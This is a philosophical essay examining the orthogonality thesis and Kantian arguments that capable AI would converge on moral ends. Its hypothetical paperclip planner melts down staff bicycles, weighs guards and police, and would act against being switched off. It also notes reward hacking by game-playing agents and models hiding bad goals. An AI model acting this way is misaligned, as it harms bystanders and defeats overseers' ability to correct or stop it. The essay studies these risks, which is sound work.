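Bostrom also denies that his thesis depends on Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. Even if believing that suffering is bad were enough to motivate an agent to prevent it, the agent might have a standing desire for paperclips strong enough to override that motivation. It might also be very intelligent yet never form that belief. Or it might work so differently from us that it had nothing much like beliefs and desires, and still steer events towards a goal.

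In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong tries to remove even more of the associations of the word "intelligence". He suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word, because what matters is whether a system can achieve its goals in varied situations. He counts something as having a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever happens, ice cream is probably among its goals. Armstrong observes that it sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task.

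Rewording the claim can't settle the matter, since the first version might sound plausible because it is true. But Armstrong also argues from an imagined Oracle, a machine that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. We could connect it to a much simpler machine with any goal we liked. The simpler machine would ask what each of its options would lead to and choose the one that best served its goal, so the two together would be a superintelligent system with that goal. Someone who thinks that great intelligence brings particular ends could reply that the Oracle would have those ends too and would refuse to help. But they would then have to say that nobody could ever build a very good predictor that simply answered questions.

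Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. According to the weak form, for any achievable goal there is some possible agent that pursues it intelligently. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no special defect or complication. If aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip, we could work out how to make a lot of them without any particular difficulty, and an agent that simply wanted paperclips could be just as good at it. The strong form would be false if this agent had to be bad at reflection to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless. The strong form is probably the better target for anyone using Korsgaard's argument against Bostrom.

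### An argument for convergence

We can use Korsgaard's and Hampton's premises to argue for something like the claim that intelligent machines would be good, though neither of them argued for that claim. An optimizer here is a system that searches for and carries out actions that score highly by some measure.

1. Optimizers take means to ends.
2. Whatever takes means to ends is subject to the instrumental principle.
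3. The instrumental principle has authority over an agent only if some ends have rational authority for it.
4. So some ends have rational authority for every optimizer.
5. A sufficiently capable optimizer will recognize these ends.
6. An optimizer that recognizes them will be moved to pursue them in preference to anything else.
7. So every sufficiently capable optimizer will pursue them.

Korsgaard supplies the third step. Hampton's conclusion cannot replace it, because she shows at most that some norms bind agents whatever they want, not that any ends do. I have already questioned the third step, because people can be incoherent even if none of their ends is worth having. I will grant it here, because the other steps raise separate problems when we apply them to machines.

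### A planner with a fixed score

Suppose a planner runs a paperclip factory. Every morning it lists some plans, predicts the outcome of each, and carries out the one with the highest expected number of paperclips by evening. Its engineers chose this score, and the planner cannot change it.

Today the planner is comparing three plans. Running the machines as they are would produce 10,000 paperclips, and repairing them first would produce 14,000. Melting down the staff's bicycles for wire would produce 16,000, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a guard will intervene, in which case it would produce only 1,000. The expected number for this last plan is 0.9 × 16,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 14,500, so the planner melts down the bicycles.

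We can use the planner's score to predict what it would do in new circumstances, so when we say that it is taking means to an end, we are not just fitting a utility function to whatever it does. If a second guard raised the chance of interference to 20 per cent, the expected number would fall to 13,000, and the planner would repair the machines instead. But we can make similar predictions about a spider by assuming that its goal is to catch flies, so to reach the second step of the argument we also have to show that the planner is bound by a norm.

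The possibility of error doesn't show this. A faulty circuit might make the planner carry out its second-best plan, and its engineers would say something had gone wrong. But a thermostat can go wrong in the same way, and nobody thinks a broken thermostat is irrational.

For Korsgaard, an agent is bound by the instrumental principle because it wills its ends, which involves setting itself to be their cause and giving itself a law. The planner did not adopt its score and never considers whether to act on it. Korsgaard's theory allows for creatures that are intelligent without willing anything in this sense. As Kohler (2021) explains, she distinguishes intelligence, the ability to make new connections through learning, from reason. An intelligent animal can choose between hiding places, but it has no control over what makes a hiding place worth choosing. The planner is much better than any animal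 at choosing means, but it has no more control over its ends than an animal does.

Other philosophers who start from Kant have reached similar conclusions about machines. Jo, in *Can AI Will?*, argues that a moral agent must be able to ascribe desires to itself, and that cognitive ability is no substitute for this. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, think that a Kantian machine is not feasible. Engineers use "autonomous" in a much weaker sense than Kant's, which is giving oneself a law. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, explains that they apply the word to systems that learn for themselves how to satisfy objectives or rewards that someone else has programmed.

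If these philosophers are right, the planner isn't subject to the instrumental principle, so the argument for convergence doesn't apply to it and nothing follows about which ends have authority for it. The planner's effect on the staff is the same either way, since they still have to walk home.

### Defining harmful machines out of agency

John Hooker thinks that machines could be agents, and that any machine agent would be ethical. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker 2018), he counts behaviour as action if we can explain it by reasons the agent itself gives, even if we can also explain it by the agent's circuits. Suppose a household robot leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, it says that its mechanic has found rust in its joints and told it to avoid water. If such conversations are routine, the owner can reasonably treat the robot as an agent.

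Hooker adds that the reasons must be coherent, and he thinks the reasons for unethical behaviour never are. If I lie because it is convenient, I am committed to holding that everyone may lie when convenient. But then nobody would believe my lie, and I would have no reason to tell it. So my lie has no coherent explanation in terms of reasons, and Hooker concludes that it is not really an action. On this view, an autonomous machine is ethical because unethical behaviour doesn't count as an exercise of autonomy.

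This does little to protect anyone. Hooker himself imagines a robot that does nothing except destroy the furniture whenever its owner is out of town. He says the owner may lock it in a closet because it has no autonomy to violate. He may be right about what the owner owes the robot, but it would still destroy the furniture if it were not locked up.

Harmful behaviour probably does not always rest on incoherent reasons, either. If every factory planner melted down bicycles to make paperclips, there would still be more paperclips. Hooker separately argues against violating the autonomy of others because I would be endorsing the violation of my own autonomy by anyone with the same reasons. Most people would find that hard to accept, but the planner would not, because being dismantled would raise its score if its parts made enough paperclips.

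Sanwoolu (2025) proposes more modestly in *Kantian deontology for AI* that AI systems could follow Kantian principles without being moral agents in Kant's sense. This may be useful to engineers, but it does not support convergence, because they would have to choose the principles and build them in.

### If the planner wills its end

A more sophisticated planner might be an agent by Korsgaard's standards. Suppose it can think about itself, ask whether to go on making paperclips, and commit itself to doing so. It is then subject to the instrumental principle, and we are still granting that this means some ends must have authority for it.

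The argument does not require these ends to be the same for every optimizer. Korsgaard's heroic existentialist walks to Trieste just because he has decided to, and she allows that he might satisfy her requirement by treating his decision as a reason. The planner could treat its decision to make paperclips in the same way. Recognizing that end's authority would then only encourage it to keep making them.

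Korsgaard argues that agents must value their own humanity, or reflective nature. If her argument applied to the planner, the planner would have an end besides making paperclips, but that end wouldn't protect anyone else. It might also give the planner a reason to resist being switched off. Extending the argument to valuing other people requires Korsgaard's further claim that reasons are public, which the example of the coherent Caligula gave us reason to doubt.

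Even if every capable optimizer accepted a Kantian morality, we might not get all that we hoped for. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out that Kantian machines would have a duty not to lie to us or kill us, but would not necessarily care about our wellbeing. They would still be better than the planner. But someone who expects capable machines to be good for us has to argue about which morality is correct, not only that there is one.

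### Whether a capable reasoner would find the right ends

The best support for the fifth step comes from a comparison with mathematics. A machine clever enough to take over the world would have to know a great deal of mathematics, which it could not learn by observation alone. If there are moral truths that we also discover by thinking, it would be odd for such a machine to miss only those. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to share moral values. The paper adds that a machine that is a genuine moral agent would accept these values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

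The comparison leaves out a difference in the effects of mistakes. If the planner gets its arithmetic wrong, it makes fewer paperclips, so anything that improves its planning will tend to correct its arithmetic. A false view about what is worth doing might never reduce the number of paperclips it makes. The planner would benefit from knowing what *people* think is right, because it has to predict what guards will do. But someone can know enough about a religion to predict exactly how its followers will behave without learning whether it is true.

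Bostrom suggests that the fifth step could also fail because understanding moral facts might require some faculty that planning does not. For instance, perhaps nobody can fully understand why pain is bad without having felt any. We therefore can't infer from a capable machine's skill at other things that it would know moral truths, although it might.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

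In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung grants that a superintelligence, a system vastly more intelligent than humans, would be better than any human at answering moral questions, but argues that it might not care about the answers. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, changing that goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it has no reason to change it. Arbital makes the same point with a story about Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people because he knows that people would die if he took it.

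Korsgaard could object that Dung is assuming instrumentalism, because he seems to suppose that an agent can have a reason to give up a goal only if doing so serves the goals it already has. As a claim about reasons, that would beg the question. But Dung only needs a claim about what causes the system to act, and the factory planner is designed so that only a change in the expected number of paperclips can change which plan it carries out.

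Olle Häggström has suggested that moral internalism might link moral knowledge to motivation. In the strong form that Dung discusses, this is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. If this view is correct, and there are moral truths that a superintelligence would know, it seems that the superintelligence must be motivated to act morally. Dung reports that in a 2020 survey about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent internalism. He warns that realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists.

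Dung replies that internalists are making a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. They accept that some people can talk well about ethics and remain unmoved by it, but say that these people do not sincerely judge that they ought to do anything, perhaps because they are only repeating what others call right. So if a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Dung remarks, "This is not comforting." Many internalists also hold only that moral judgments motivate people who are practically rational or psychologically normal, and a machine might be neither.

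This reply seems decisive against the attempt to derive good behaviour from internalism alone. Korsgaard also cannot easily guarantee that recognizing an end will move an agent to pursue it. She thinks Howard can know he has every reason to accept the injections and still run out of the clinic. She also holds that reason can guide only a will capable of resisting it. By her standard, if capable optimizers could not help pursuing the ends that have authority, those ends would not be norms for them.

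*Against Coercion* has a similar problem. It says that we deserve praise and blame only because we can break moral rules, but it also says that an AI that is a genuine moral agent *will* adopt the right values. If such an AI can break the rules, we need some further reason to think that it won't.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the argument that superintelligent AI might destroy humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if the first is about general intelligence like our own and the second is about instrumental intelligence. The conclusion does not follow from the premises when they are read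 this way.

Müller and Cannon say that general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It would be dangerous only if it could work out that it will not win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. But it would remain devoted to Go only if it could never think that some things matter more than winning, or that it should avoid stabbing its opponent because that would hurt her. They see no reason why it could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

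They are right that it would be arbitrary to suppose that such a machine could not have moral thoughts, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't require this. The factory planner can take into account that people will be upset about their bicycles, and must do so if upset people call the police. It could also recognize that most people consider bicycles more important than paperclips. These facts affect what it does only if they affect the expected number of paperclips. The possibility that someone will turn it off does affect that number, so the planner acts on it. It can therefore consider guards, police and electricity supplies as well as machines and wire, without ever reconsidering its score.

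Müller and Cannon anticipate the suggestion that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation. They doubt this is possible, and ask whether a superintelligence without any motivation would be dangerous. The planner does have motivation in the relevant sense, though none of it is moral. They also say that anyone who relies on this suggestion no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. That may be true, but the danger would be the same. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, likewise concludes that the argument for existential risk survives their criticism.

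Müller and Cannon are right that people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and a machine that closely resembled us might do so too. Dung answers that reflection doesn't make us give up basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, and that a machine's final goal may be more like one of these. But people sometimes override even basic drives, as when they starve themselves for a cause. A machine that did revise its goals might still not become safe. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and a superintelligence might find them convincing.

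### Machines that have to learn their goals

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Steve Petersen (2016) offers a different argument for convergence, which does not depend on showing that machines are bound by the instrumental principle. He mentions Korsgaard's idea that being a coherent agent is enough to make someone ethical, but sets it aside as too controversial because of Caligula. Instead, he questions whether a superintelligence could have a fixed goal like the planner's.

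Even "make as many paperclips as possible" is hard to turn into a program. We would have to say whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, and whether something is still a paperclip once all the paper has been turned into paperclips. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so Petersen thinks the machine would have to learn what its final goal is. This looks impossible, since learning requires a standard. If the machine corrects its goal by reference to a further goal, then that further goal was its final one all along, and if it corrects its goal without reference to anything, the change is arbitrary.

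Petersen proposes that the machine could solve this by using coherence as the standard. It would adjust its idea of its goal and its beliefs about the world until they fit together, much as people do when they work out what they really want. He argues that this would lead it towards ethics.

1. A coherent agent's plans must fit with the goals of its future selves, or it will undo its own work.
2. Because programs can be copied and altered, there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate descendant. What connects them is the goal that one passes on to the other.
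3. The same connection runs backwards to the machine's human designers, so what they wanted helps to determine what its goal is. Presumably they wanted paperclips that someone could use.
4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and those of other people.
5. So the machine will look for coherence among everyone's goals, which is at least very close to ethical reasoning.

The third step is persuasive, because a machine that is unsure what its designers meant by "paperclip" should find out what they wanted paperclips for. The fourth step is much weaker. If agents are connected by passing on a goal, then the planner has no such connection to a woman who wants her bicycle back. Petersen replies that while the machine is still learning its goal, there is no settled fact about whose goals it shares. But the lack of a sharp line does not make everybody's goals equally relevant, just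 as plenty of people are clearly not bald even though there is no sharp line between being bald and not being bald.

Someone can also learn what people want without adopting their goals, as Kant's poisoner may when he studies what his victim likes to drink. Petersen's machine has to treat other people's goals as evidence about its own, and it is hard to see why coherence alone would make it do this with strangers' goals.

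Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and he admits that his reasoning does not apply to a machine whose goal is simple enough to specify exactly. If we could define a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, and this definition was enough to start a superintelligence, he thinks we would "still be in serious trouble".

### Possible goals and likely goals

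It does not follow that we are likely to build anything like the factory planner. Bostrom says in a note that his thesis is about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be difficult in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending this claim about possibility and then shifting to a claim about how likely hostile AI is. It adds that Armstrong argues only against the unnecessarily strong view that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. An opponent could instead think that a great many goals are possible but that a few are far more likely than the rest.

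The complaint is fair, because many goals can be possible without being equally likely. Armstrong expects the first AIs to come from particular teams aiming at a narrow range of goals, and he regards the thesis mainly as a warning to them that intelligence will not make up for their mistakes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise treats the thesis as denying that great skill at means-end reasoning guarantees concern for human welfare or the moral good.

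Which goals are likely depends on how people make these systems. Dung points out that developers train most advanced AI systems at least partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get as much reward as it can from a function specified by someone else. Reinforcement learning works with almost any reward function, including pointless ones. Some systems trained to play video games have learned to collect rewards by going in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether almost any reward function could also produce a system able to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks. If only some could, very capable machines might tend to have similar goals, though not because those goals had any authority.

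*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values are more closely connected. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always involves values. The paper therefore regards the paperclip maximizer story as highly unrealistic. But cats and mice both evolved, and a cat's values don't stop it from killing mice. The argument gives us reason to expect evolved creatures to have values of some kind, but not to expect every capable system to have the same values.

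*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses evidence about language models and argues that they understand morality well and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal than the machines in Bostrom's stories. It accepts that their goals may still generalize somewhat badly to new situations, and that bad goals may be hard to detect in a system with an incentive to hide them. Good answers to moral questions are therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave when it isn't being asked such questions.

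If a language model turns out to be considerate, its training is a more obvious explanation than the authority of any end. To show that reason was responsible, we would need to see systems with different training, including training towards bad goals, move towards the same ends as they became more capable. The video-game systems that go round in circles show no sign of this, but they can do little besides play their games.
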